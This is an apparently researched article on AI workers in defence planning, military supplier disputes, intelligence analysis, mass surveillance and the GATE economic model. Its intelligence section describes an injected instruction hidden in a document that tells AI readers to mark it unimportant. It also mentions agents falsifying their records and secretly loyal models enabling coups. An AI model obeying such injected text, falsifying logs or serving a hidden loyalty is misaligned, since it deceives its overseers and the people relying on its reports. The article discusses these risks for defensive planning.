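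This works only if answers are easy to check. A computer can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, but to check a new kind of armour, somebody has to make a plate and shoot at it. The copies may also share the same blind spots.

Generous and colleagues think that defence planning has depended on countries building weapons about as fast as scientific advances give their enemies ways to defeat them. They point to proteins, whose shapes matter for both medicine and biological defence. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, computers would have needed until the 2070s to predict those shapes almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, did it by 2020.

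AlphaFold is a striking case, but perhaps an unusually easy one. It learned from a huge public collection of proteins whose shapes scientists had already worked out, and nobody has comparable data on enemy submarines.

The paper calls on the nuclear laboratories to run such searches themselves on a large scale, because no theory can predict what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer would find. It also favours preparing many different ways to retaliate instead of relying on repairs to existing weapons, since even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. AI workers could speed up the calculations, but the laboratories would still have to make and test the parts. The authors admit that a greater variety of weapons could start an arms race. They also have an institutional interest, because Los Alamos would get some of the work.

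### If undersea sensing advanced ten times faster

The OpenAI paper, which Jason Pruet also led, gives a more dramatic example of the two clocks. If by 2030 AI made submarine-detection technology advance ten times as fast as before, the next ten years would bring a century of ordinary progress. By 2040 the technology would be where planners had expected it to be in 2130.

The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles until late this century, perhaps 2080. By 2040, before the last one's first patrol, they would face sensors fifty years ahead of any that planners had expected them to meet, even at the end of their service.

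Submarines are the part of the American nuclear force that is hardest for an enemy to find, so losing that concealment would weaken deterrence. Britain would be worse off than the United States because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

The paper gives one way this could happen. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors can detect very small disturbances. Today's superconductors need extreme cold, which is hard to maintain at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for ones that work at higher temperatures, so far without a confirmed breakthrough.

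Even a breakthrough would leave a great deal to build. The magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times as sensitive detects a submarine from only ten times as far away, or less if natural noise hides the signal. If the range rose from one kilometre to ten, each sensor could watch about 300 square kilometres instead of three, and covering a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would take about 32,000 sensors instead of 3.2 million. The project would no longer be impossible, but it would still be enormous, because ships would have to place the sensors across an ocean, keep them powered and get their data ashore. The Americans would probably notice, and could remove sensors, send out decoys or patrol elsewhere.

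Fearon's point about attacks with thousands of steps would then apply to sinking nearly all the submarines at once. But deterrence could become less stable long before such an attack was possible. A government that merely suspected an enemy could see its submarines might build more warheads, or plan to fire them earlier in a crisis.

OpenAI has an interest in such examples because it sells AI to the Pentagon. The paper is dated 6 February 2026, and three days later the Pentagon announced that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, as MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reports. The factor of ten is an assumption. It matches the ambition of Microsoft's chief executive, quoted in the paper, to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The paper also quotes two sceptics, Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories,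 so that researchers keep those theories for longer. The paper acknowledges that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science.

The example is still useful for testing a plan. A navy can ask what it would do if its submarines became visible in 2040, and may decide to leave room on board for equipment that nobody has invented yet.

### When the supplier sets conditions

A military that gave much of its staff work to AI would depend on whoever made the models. The Pentagon and Anthropic have already had a dispute over this. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare.

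On 27 February, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a company because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. But it also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic called this contradictory, and the requirement was also a sign that Claude was hard to replace.

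Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. The first law covers sabotage by an adversary, while the second covers manipulation by "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

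The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's concern that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment.

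The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

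The Pentagon's concern would be much stronger with a real AI workforce. A colleague can take over from a human planner who refuses an order, but if a model refuses, every copy of it will probably refuse at the same time. The Pentagon could avoid this by buying from another supplier, which was all the California judge thought it needed to do. But a contractor's software may contain Claude, so a department that only stopped its own purchases might still depend on the model without knowing where.

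Replacing a model also takes time. Officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic by October, about seven months after Hegseth's order (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That would be far too long in the middle of a war. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a country would need to redirect its computing power in an emergency, and an armed force could also measure how long it would need to replace its main model.

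The new supplier may have conditions of its own. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. A military that wanted no conditions could run an open model on its own machines, if it could accept one less capable than the best.

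### An army that needs few people's consent

A refusal that endangers an operation could also prevent a crime. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed within days. A leader whose planners, analysts and eventually drone operators were all AI would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Tom Davidson, who made the estimate for GPT-4, described this danger with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research group Forethought published in April 2025. A president or general could have AI workers made personally loyal to him and use them in place of officials who might object. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that loyalty would spread to every ministry that used the model. Or a small group could keep the best models to itself and use them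 for hacking, weapons development and planning while everyone else had weaker ones.

A coup needs soldiers as long as they carry the weapons, because AI workers in a data center cannot occupy a television station. But it also needs people to write orders, arrange transport and work out who might resist, and each of them could warn somebody. If 1,000 people had to know of a plot and each had a 1% chance of giving it away, the secret would almost certainly get out. If AI workers did enough of this work to reduce the number to 50, the plot would have about a 60% chance of staying secret.

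AI workers might also make coups harder. If they kept records that Congress and the courts could read, a general who asked them to plan the arrest of the opposition would leave evidence against himself in thousands of those records. This protection would fail if the general could change their instructions or delete the records, so someone outside his chain of command would need to control both.

Davidson and his colleagues want military AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and they want independent experts to check models for secret loyalties. But an AI that can refuse an illegal order can also refuse a legal one by mistake, perhaps while troops are under fire. This problem divided the Pentagon and Anthropic. American soldiers must already disobey clearly unlawful orders, so a similar rule for AI would extend an existing principle. Congress could write a short list of orders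 that no military AI may carry out, which would take the decision away from both the company and the defense secretary.

Using several suppliers would also help, because a loyalty hidden in one company's model would probably be missing from the others. The Pentagon already has seven companies on its classified networks, although some supply chips or cloud services and may not provide their own models.

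## What intelligence services would do with AI workers: machine analysts at US agencies

American spy agencies collect far more than their staff can read. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies maps and satellite images, describes keeping up through human analysis alone as "an impossible mathematical equation". The agencies would therefore have plenty of work for AI workers immediately. Several already use AI for parts of the job.

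By June 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) was circulating intelligence reports that no person had worked on. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said these reports are labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The label also shows whether software interpreted the image or distributed the report, so that a general or the president can decide how far to trust the report.

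The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was more cautious at first. In 2024 its OSIRIS system summarised news and other public material, but Ewbank (2024) stressed that it did not produce finished analysis. In April 2026 the deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had generated an intelligence report with AI for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He said AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft and edit, and that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part in producing the report and suggests that it may be the first of its kind, though the NGA's machine-made reports also have a good claim to be the first. Neither article gives the report's subject or says whether its conclusions were right.

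The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, also wants AI to sift its data. Its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster", according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The agency planned to open a mission center for AI starting in October, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*.

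### From collection to warning

AI already saves time in collection, the first stage of intelligence work. In tests, the NGA cut the time needed to request a satellite image from 60 minutes to five (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). An office with that system could make twelve times as many requests in a day, but the satellites could not take that many more pictures, so somebody would have to reject more requests.

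The shortage of people is worst in translation and sorting. Suppose a service records a million phone calls a day, averaging three minutes each. Listening to them all would take 50,000 hours, a day's work for 6,250 linguists. A service with 300 linguists can listen to only about one call in twenty. At Epoch AI's rate of about 15 AI workers per H100-equivalent, about 420 H100-equivalents could handle every call. Fewer might be enough, because translation takes fewer tokens than the programming tasks that rate is based on.

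The CIA tried AI for translation and data processing as part of 300 projects in 2025, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports that software at the NGA scans each image first and helps analysts decide which ones to open, and that the analysts' notes are then used to improve the system.

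Map-making gives an idea of the gains. Whitworth said that new software let the NGA produce 7,500 maps of Latin America in about seven and a half weeks instead of seven and a half years, roughly 50 times faster. The time for a single map fell much further, from two months to 20 minutes. At 20 minutes a map, two machines running day and night could have made all the maps in seven and a half weeks, so the agency either used very few machines or spent much of the time on other steps, such as checking.

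Even after AI workers had read everything an agency had collected, it would still lack secrets that nobody had written down or that it could not reach. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who used to recruit sources for the CIA, cites as examples foreign leaders' intentions and files on computers with no outside connection. If a president has told only two people that he means to invade, a million analysts reading his ministries' mail may find nothing. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Mulligan expects human spies to become more valuable as AI makes other kinds of collection cheap for every country. His old job may have influenced that view, but it is hard to see how more readers would uncover a plan that nobody has written down.

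Others think agencies have enough information but too little time to use it. *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that agencies are limited by what they can prioritise, interpret and act on in time. Checking takes up much of that time. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, an analyst may get a list of connections from AI in seconds, then wait hours or days for comments from other agencies and approval from superiors. If 10,000 AI analysts each drafted one report a day, and a person needed an hour to check each, the agency would need 1,250 people checking them for eight hours a day.

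Agencies will be tempted to check the machines' work less. Whitworth said 20 soldiers using NGA software had matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the Iraq war, though he gave no figures for accuracy. He also said Army leaders want units to accept or reject a thousand targets an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target.

Warning of an attack is harder still, because real attacks are rare. Suppose AI analysts watch 200 foreign military bases and raise a false alarm about each base one day in a hundred. That makes two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If a real attack comes once in five years, only about one alarm in 3,650 is genuine, and the officers on duty will probably have stopped paying attention long before that one comes. Whitworth wants people to double-check AI on warning and targeting, but they can do this properly only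 if there are few alarms.

Finally, someone has to read what the machine analysts produce. Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and sense-making, because a president cannot photograph missile sites himself. He cannot delegate his own decision in the same way. Cabinet members have no more hours in the day than before, but according to Whitworth, the NGA was publishing its key reports, which have cabinet-level readers, at nearly eight times the rate of three years earlier.

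### A thousand copies of one analyst

An agency that doubts an AI analyst's conclusion can ask one or a thousand other copies to check it. Agreement among the copies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all learned from the same data and are likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a neighbour's army gathers near the border, as it often does for exercises, and the chance of an invasion, based on past experience, is 10%. An analyst who studies the evidence predicts an invasion 70% of the time when one is coming and 30% of the time when none is. If she predicts one now, the odds of invasion, which were 1 to 9, are multiplied by 70/30, and the probability rises to about 21%. If ten independent analysts of the same quality all predict an invasion, the odds are multiplied by 70/30 ten times, and the probability rises to more than 99%.

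If a thousand copies of one equally accurate model replaced them, the copies would all read the same documents and always reach the same conclusion. The other 999 would add no information to the first copy's answer, so the probability would still be only 21%. But a minister who heard that a thousand analysts agreed might well mobilise the army.

Real copies sometimes disagree. If an agency averages their estimates, statisticians can work out how many independent opinions the average is worth:

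effective opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between two copies' errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent analysts, and so are a million, because the equivalent number of independent analysts can never exceed 1/ρ.

The correlation may be much higher, since GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of METR's longer tasks and always failed on another third. If it had an even chance of success on each of the rest, the correlation was about two-thirds, and no number of copies would be worth more than one and a half independent analysts. This figure may exaggerate the problem, because intelligence questions may differ from METR's programming tasks, and some of those tasks would probably have been too hard for most people too.

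Adding a second model would help more than adding copies of the first. If errors were as correlated among the second model's copies as among the first's, but unrelated between the two models, the agency would have three effective opinions instead of one and a half. In practice the gain would be smaller, because different companies train their models on much of the same public text. An agency could also give each copy different documents, or tell some copies to argue the opposite case, but neither would remove an error that all the copies had learned in training.

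Human reviewers may not catch the mistake either. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. It adds that analysts can spread an illusion of understanding as they share their work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, leaves analytic bias to its general standards for analysis (*ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*). Those standards could require each report to state how many different models supported its conclusion, rather than how many copies.

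### How an enemy could attack machine analysts

An enemy could exploit this shared judgement by planting false material. Mulligan imagines a country that makes ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value. If there were 1,000 real calls a day, the AI workers might transcribe all 11,000 within minutes, but 10,000 of the transcripts would be fake. He thinks a human source who knew which calls had taken place could pick out the real ones. However, paid informers can also use AI to invent secrets and forge supporting documents, so the agency would have to check its sources more carefully too.

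Forgers have always fooled human analysts, but a memo that fools one may look wrong to a colleague who once worked with the ministry it supposedly came from. If the analysts are machines, an enemy with the same model can keep rewriting the memo until his own copy classifies it as genuine. This is especially easy if the service uses an open model. The forger could also hide an instruction in the document for any AI reading it to mark the file as unimportant. A badly protected model might follow that instruction, even though a human reader would find it suspicious.

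Hackers could plant such material directly in an agency's files. In November 2026, US agencies discovered a breach of a system that the CIA, NGA and ODNI use to analyse public information, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). Officials said no classified data was involved and did not report any tampering. Analysts need access to outside websites to collect public information, so this part of their work is hard to isolate from the internet.

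Sharing knowledge between copies of an AI worker can also expose secrets. Intelligence services keep their most sensitive secrets in compartments, so that an officer who knows one source's name does not learn the others. AI workers can fit this system at first, because a running copy does not pick up what the others read. But if an agency passed one copy's notes to all the others, or trained the next version on everybody's reports, it would remove the separation between compartments. A copy working on fishing disputes might then reveal the name of a spy in a foreign ministry.

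Keeping every copy in its own compartment also makes it harder to connect related information. With 1,000 compartments, an important clue could be split across any of 499,500 pairs. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) proposes unifying data and letting AI send each finding to the people who need it. But the AI would need access to every secret it routes, which would make it the most valuable target in the agency. A safer compromise might be to let a few copies search everything, but only allow them to tell two human officers that they should talk to each other.

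An AI worker could become an insider threat. Human traitors usually want money or revenge, but a convincing message might be enough to recruit an AI worker, like the "GO" that brought one agent back into the July break-in. Security officers also catch human spies by noticing who opens files outside their job, which wouldn't work on an AI analyst if its job is to open all of them. Its records might not help either, since it could falsify them, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

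One advantage of AI workers is that an agency can test a model for loyalty once and apply the result to every copy, but any fault the test misses will also be in every copy. A model from a second company could monitor the first, and Ellis already wants several suppliers so that no company can limit the CIA's work. The CIA does not intend to wait until everything is safe. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said that a "risk-free approach" to new technology does not exist (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

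The greatest loss would be the theft of the model weights. A country that stole them could run as many copies of the analyst as its chips allowed, whereas recruiting an enemy analyst gains it only one person, who must help in secret and may be caught. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could run about 1.5 million analysts if the model needed no more computing power than GPT-5. The owner's copies would keep working as before, so the theft might go unnoticed for months.

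The thief might also obtain information the model was trained on. Whitworth said the NGA was starting to train leading commercial models on its own past reports, and some of their contents will end up in the weights. A rival could question its stolen copy about the reports and use it to test forgeries. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises a similar worry that AI companies may discover new ways to break codes and then have them stolen by hackers.

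An AI model's weights are small enough to carry out of the building. A trillion weights at one byte each would fill a terabyte, which fits on a disk smaller than a phone. Stealing them over a network takes longer, and the agency can slow the theft further by limiting the connection's speed. Copying a terabyte takes 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but nearly four months at 100 kilobytes a second. Even the slower connection could carry the AI workers' finished reports, because most of their reasoning could stay inside the agency.

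### Estimating how many AI workers a rival has

An intelligence service would also have to estimate the size of the other side's AI workforce. It could start by counting chips, but power supplies are easier to see from above. Suppose satellite photographs show a new Chinese data center with power lines that can carry 100 megawatts. If each H100-equivalent chip needs between 0.7 and 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site could hold roughly 70,000 to 140,000 chips. Those chips could run between one and two million AI workers of GPT-5's quality.

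The photographs do not show what the chips are doing. If only a tenth of them run AI workers and the rest train new models, there may be just 100,000 workers. If the company has a secret model that does the same work with a tenth of the computing, there may be 20 million. The power supply leaves the estimate uncertain by a factor of two, and not knowing how the chips are used or how efficient the model is multiplies that by a hundred. Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad would add workers that the photographs would not reveal.

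Intelligence services know least about secret models, because they can easily test only the models that companies release. Most of the agents in the July break-in ran on an unreleased model, so a foreign service that had carefully tested every OpenAI product would have learned little about that model.

The NSA has a way to reduce this gap at home. It wants access to all AI models and has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), though its deputy director did not say which companies take part. If the NSA found that American companies' secret models were usually six months ahead of their public ones, it could assume a similar lead in China, but that would still be a guess.

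A sudden rise in cyberattacks might also be a sign of a large AI workforce, but it could have other causes. Officials believe the hackers in the November breach used Artex, an AI hacking tool made by a Chinese engineer. This raised suspicions about Beijing, though investigators had not identified those responsible, according to Outlook India's *CIA Hacked*. Artex has been public since July, so its use is weak evidence of who was behind the attack or how many AI workers China has.

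A well-placed source could provide information that satellite photographs don't show. Ellis said the CIA had doubled its reporting on foreign technology. Mulligan wants every case officer to learn the basics of AI, because an officer who does not understand a remark will not report it. If an engineer mentions over dinner that half of a data center has switched from training to running agents, that could narrow the estimate more than another month of photographs. Mulligan thinks some AI researchers might cooperate because they fear what they are building. But a rival could send an engineer to exaggerate if it wanted to look strong, or to complain about broken chips if it was planning a surprise.

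### Surveillance when nobody needs to listen

The shortage of analysts has also protected ordinary people. A government may record every phone call, but it learns little until someone listens to the recordings. Mulligan explains that following one trained spy has until now taken several teams with vehicles and a lot of waiting, which only the most capable services could do regularly. AI can search camera footage and recordings for suspicious patterns without using people.

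Surveillance states used to need a large workforce. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180. At that ratio the United States would need 1.9 million staff, and any government would struggle to hire and pay that many people and keep them loyal. The same number of AI workers as capable as GPT-5 would need about 127,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. At GPT-5's list price, they would cost around $19 billion a year, or $55 for each person they watched.

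AI workers could not replace the Stasi's informers or the men who searched flats for it. Mulligan points out that some behaviour would defeat any system. For example, a spy can leave a message in a paper cup dropped on the pavement, and a city has too many litterers to investigate them all. But the authorities can examine every cup dropped by somebody they already suspect, and cheap AI workers would let them suspect many more people.

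Machine analysts would also suspect many of the wrong people. If a system watched 340 million Americans and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 340,000 innocent suspects. A government that relied on human police could not investigate them all and would have to raise its standard of suspicion, but AI workers would let it open a file on each one. If copies of the same model then reviewed the files, they might repeat the original mistakes.

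Old messages would also be at risk. The NSA warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later. The agency and two other US bodies said that recent advances in AI pose no immediate and widespread threat to encryption. If the encryption were eventually broken, a government with enough AI workers could read decades of private messages, including many that no human would have had time to open.

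Laws and courts would still limit a democratic government. But intelligence agencies also buy data from commercial vendors, and WPXI notes that such data can be revealing. Combining one person's purchases, movements and social media posts used to take an analyst many hours, so agencies had a practical reason to do it only for serious suspects. AI companies have added some limits in their contracts, but Ellis said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain its use of AI.

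Congress could set a firmer limit by treating an AI worker's reading of a private file as a search, even if no person ever saw the file, and requiring a warrant wherever a human officer would need one. The agency would then have to keep a record of every file its AI workers opened, in a form they could not alter, and let a court inspect it. The court would probably need its own AI workers to read the record, preferably from a different company.

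## What economic planners would face: the GATE model

AI workers would also change how much a country could produce, and so how much it could spend on defence and how long it could keep fighting. In March 2025, Epoch AI released GATE, a computer model that estimates how much and how quickly AI workers might raise the world's output.

### Adding AI workers to an economy

Economists often describe a country's output with a formula like this:

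Y = A × K^0.35 × L^0.65

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and roads), L is the number of workers and A is the general level of technology. If the number of workers grows by 10% and nothing else changes, output grows by only 6.4%, because more workers share the same capital.

The United States has about 135 million full-time workers. Suppose 7 million AI workers, Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI, joined them and could do every job as well as a person. Output would rise by about 3%, or $1 trillion a year in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. With 100 million AI workers, output would rise by about 43%. If businesses then built enough machines and buildings to match the larger workforce, the gain would reach 74%, but building them would take years.

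The formula also gives wages, assuming employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output. With 100 million AI workers, wages would fall by about 18% even though the economy would grow by 43%. Human workers' share of all income would fall from 65% to 37%, and the owners of the AI workers would collect 28%.

All this assumes that an AI worker can replace any person, including a nurse or a bricklayer. AI workers in a data center can't.

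### When half the work still needs people

Suppose instead that half of all tasks can never be done by AI. How much this limits the economic gains from AI depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, tasks are complements. For example, a hospital short of nurses gains little from extra billing clerks.

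At an elasticity of 0.5, output follows the same arithmetic as in an office that issues building permits one at a time. Each permit takes a week of paperwork and then a week of site inspection. If AI finishes the paperwork instantly, the office issues twice as many permits. Another million AI workers would not raise that number, because the inspection still takes a week.

Across the whole economy, unlimited AI workers in half of all tasks could likewise at most double the work done. If output depended only on work, it would also at most double. Under the formula above, with capital fixed, output could rise by no more than 57%.

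This limit assumes that people keep their old tasks. If the permit office retrains its clerks and doubles the number of inspectors, each inspection takes half a week and the office issues four times as many permits as it did at the start.

Job changes matter well before an economy reaches its limit. If 100 million AI workers joined the automatable half of the US economy, output would rise by 43% if about 50 million people moved to the other half, but by only 26% if nobody changed jobs. So a planner has to estimate how many people could make such a move, for example from accountant to electrician, and how soon.

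The bottleneck also protects wages. Once AI workers are so plentiful that their half of the work costs almost nothing, most of what employers spend on labour goes to the people who do the other half. Wages are most at risk if AI can do nearly all the work.

### How GATE works

GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment and automation instead of taking them as given. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three modules. Investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and automation raises output, which pays for more investment.

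The development module measures computing power after allowing for better software:

C = Q × S

Q is the number of operations that the world's usable chips can do in a year. S is how much each operation achieves compared with the start of the simulation. Research raises S at this rate:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

R is annual spending on software research, and θ sets the starting pace. GATE's default for λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. The default for φ is 0.32, so each doubling of S slows later progress by about 20%. Chips improve according to a similar equation, but better chip designs help only the chips that people buy afterwards, while better software helps every chip already in use.

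GATE assumes that 30% of computing capacity wears out each year. It also makes capacity more expensive the faster it is added, because chip factories are slow to build. At the default settings, adding a tenth to the world's stock in one year costs about a third more than normal, and adding as much as the existing stock costs ten times the normal price. That increase looks too steep for AI chips, whose capacity for 8-bit arithmetic recently grew 2.6 times in a year without a tenfold rise in prices.

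The automation module lines up all tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest. A model trained with more computing power can do tasks further along the line:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C_T − log C_min) ÷ (log C_full − log C_min)

f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and C_T is the computing power used in the largest training run. f starts at 10%, begins to rise when C_T passes C_min, and reaches 100% at C_full. By default, C_min and C_full are nearly six orders of magnitude apart, so each tenfold increase in C_T between them adds about 15 percentage points to f.

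GATE sets C_full at 10^36.5 operations, three million times Karnofsky's figure, though both come from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report. Part of the gap is because GATE counts software improvements, which can contribute up to a factor of 10,000. The rest reflects how uncertain C_full is, and GATE lets users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41.

The module then works out how many AI workers can do each task:

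N_i = computing power assigned to task i ÷ computing power one worker needs for task i

GATE repeats the division behind the earlier population estimates for every task. It assumes that an AI worker on the easiest task needs 10¹⁵ operations a year, enough for software that reads printed characters. A worker on the hardest needs 10²⁴, so OpenAI's estimated 10²⁵ operations a day would support fewer than 4,000 of them. A model can also attempt tasks somewhat beyond its training by running for longer. With a tenth of the training a task requires, it would need a hundred times the usual computing power to do the task.

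The economic module uses the same formula as the simple example, with T in place of L:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

T = (average over all tasks of (L_i + N_i)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

T is the combined work of people and machines, L_i is the number of people doing task i, and N_i is the number of AI workers doing it, which is zero if AI can't do the task. ρ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. Its default of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, so the bottlenecks are slightly weaker than in the permit office.

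Finally, the model divides the year's output between consumption, new chips, research on chips and software, and ordinary capital. An imaginary planner who knows what will happen makes this choice for the whole world, trying to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. If spending more on chips now would automate work sooner, the planner does so, which raises output and leaves more to invest the following year.

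### Growth of 20% a year

Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), reports that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Economic growth during automation would be 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that annual growth could exceed 20% when AI could do only 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% required automating 50–70% of tasks.

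Rapid growth is compatible with bottlenecks, which limit how far output can rise but still let it rise quickly towards that limit. Under GATE's default settings, if AI automated only 30% of tasks and everyone it displaced moved to other work, the economy could do at most about 2.5 times as much work as without AI. Growth of 20% a year would reach that limit in five years, even if capital kept pace. A longer boom requires AI to keep taking over new tasks, so the results depend heavily on GATE's assumption that enough computing power will eventually automate every task. Epoch AI acknowledges that many tasks would also need equipment such as robots, which GATE leaves out.

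The results also depend heavily on the imaginary planner, which would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. It would have invested that much because the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner would be worth a great deal. Unlike the planner, real companies keep only part of the benefit of their research and do not know whether full automation is possible.

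Potlogea and Ho tested these objections by making the model more pessimistic. Letting companies undervalue research barely changed the first year's investment. Adding a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks cut that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. When they also stopped displaced workers from changing tasks, the model's economy still grew by 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. East Asian economies reached similar rates at their fastest in the 20th century.

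Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain why investment in GATE was so much higher than actual investment. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt the model, since investors who could make trillions from automation have strong reasons to look for ways to do so.

With its default settings, GATE also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reported "practically falling out of our chairs" at this number. Epoch AI says that GATE's results are not Epoch's own forecasts and that the exact quantities are unreliable.

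The economist Ben Golub, in a review for Epoch AI, praised the model but questioned its fixed value for ρ. An AI system that does routine work may make an experienced engineer more valuable, and a more capable system may later supervise or replace her. GATE cannot represent that change with ρ fixed. Golub also noted that AI research can have harmful side effects, including biological hazards and political instability, so spending less on it might be better for society. But GATE is too cautious in some ways, because it leaves out any help that AI might give to research in medicine, energy or materials.

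GATE is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in a particular year. It is more useful for identifying what planners should watch, above all the share of tasks AI can do and how easily people change jobs.

### What firms and workers have done so far

By 2026, businesses were adopting AI steadily but much more slowly than GATE's planner would. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to use it. This measure counts a firm that uses a chatbot for letters the same as one that has automated its accounts, so it is a poor guide to the share of tasks that AI does.

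Software offers a better test of the bottleneck argument, because AI is already good at writing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade customers to use it. If releases followed the same arithmetic as the permit office, these figures would imply that coding was 36% of the work in a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is rough, since 180% is the top of the range, but it suggests that the bottleneck is real in the industry where AI has advanced furthest.

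AI may already be hurting young workers' job prospects. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, did not find widespread displacement, but they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

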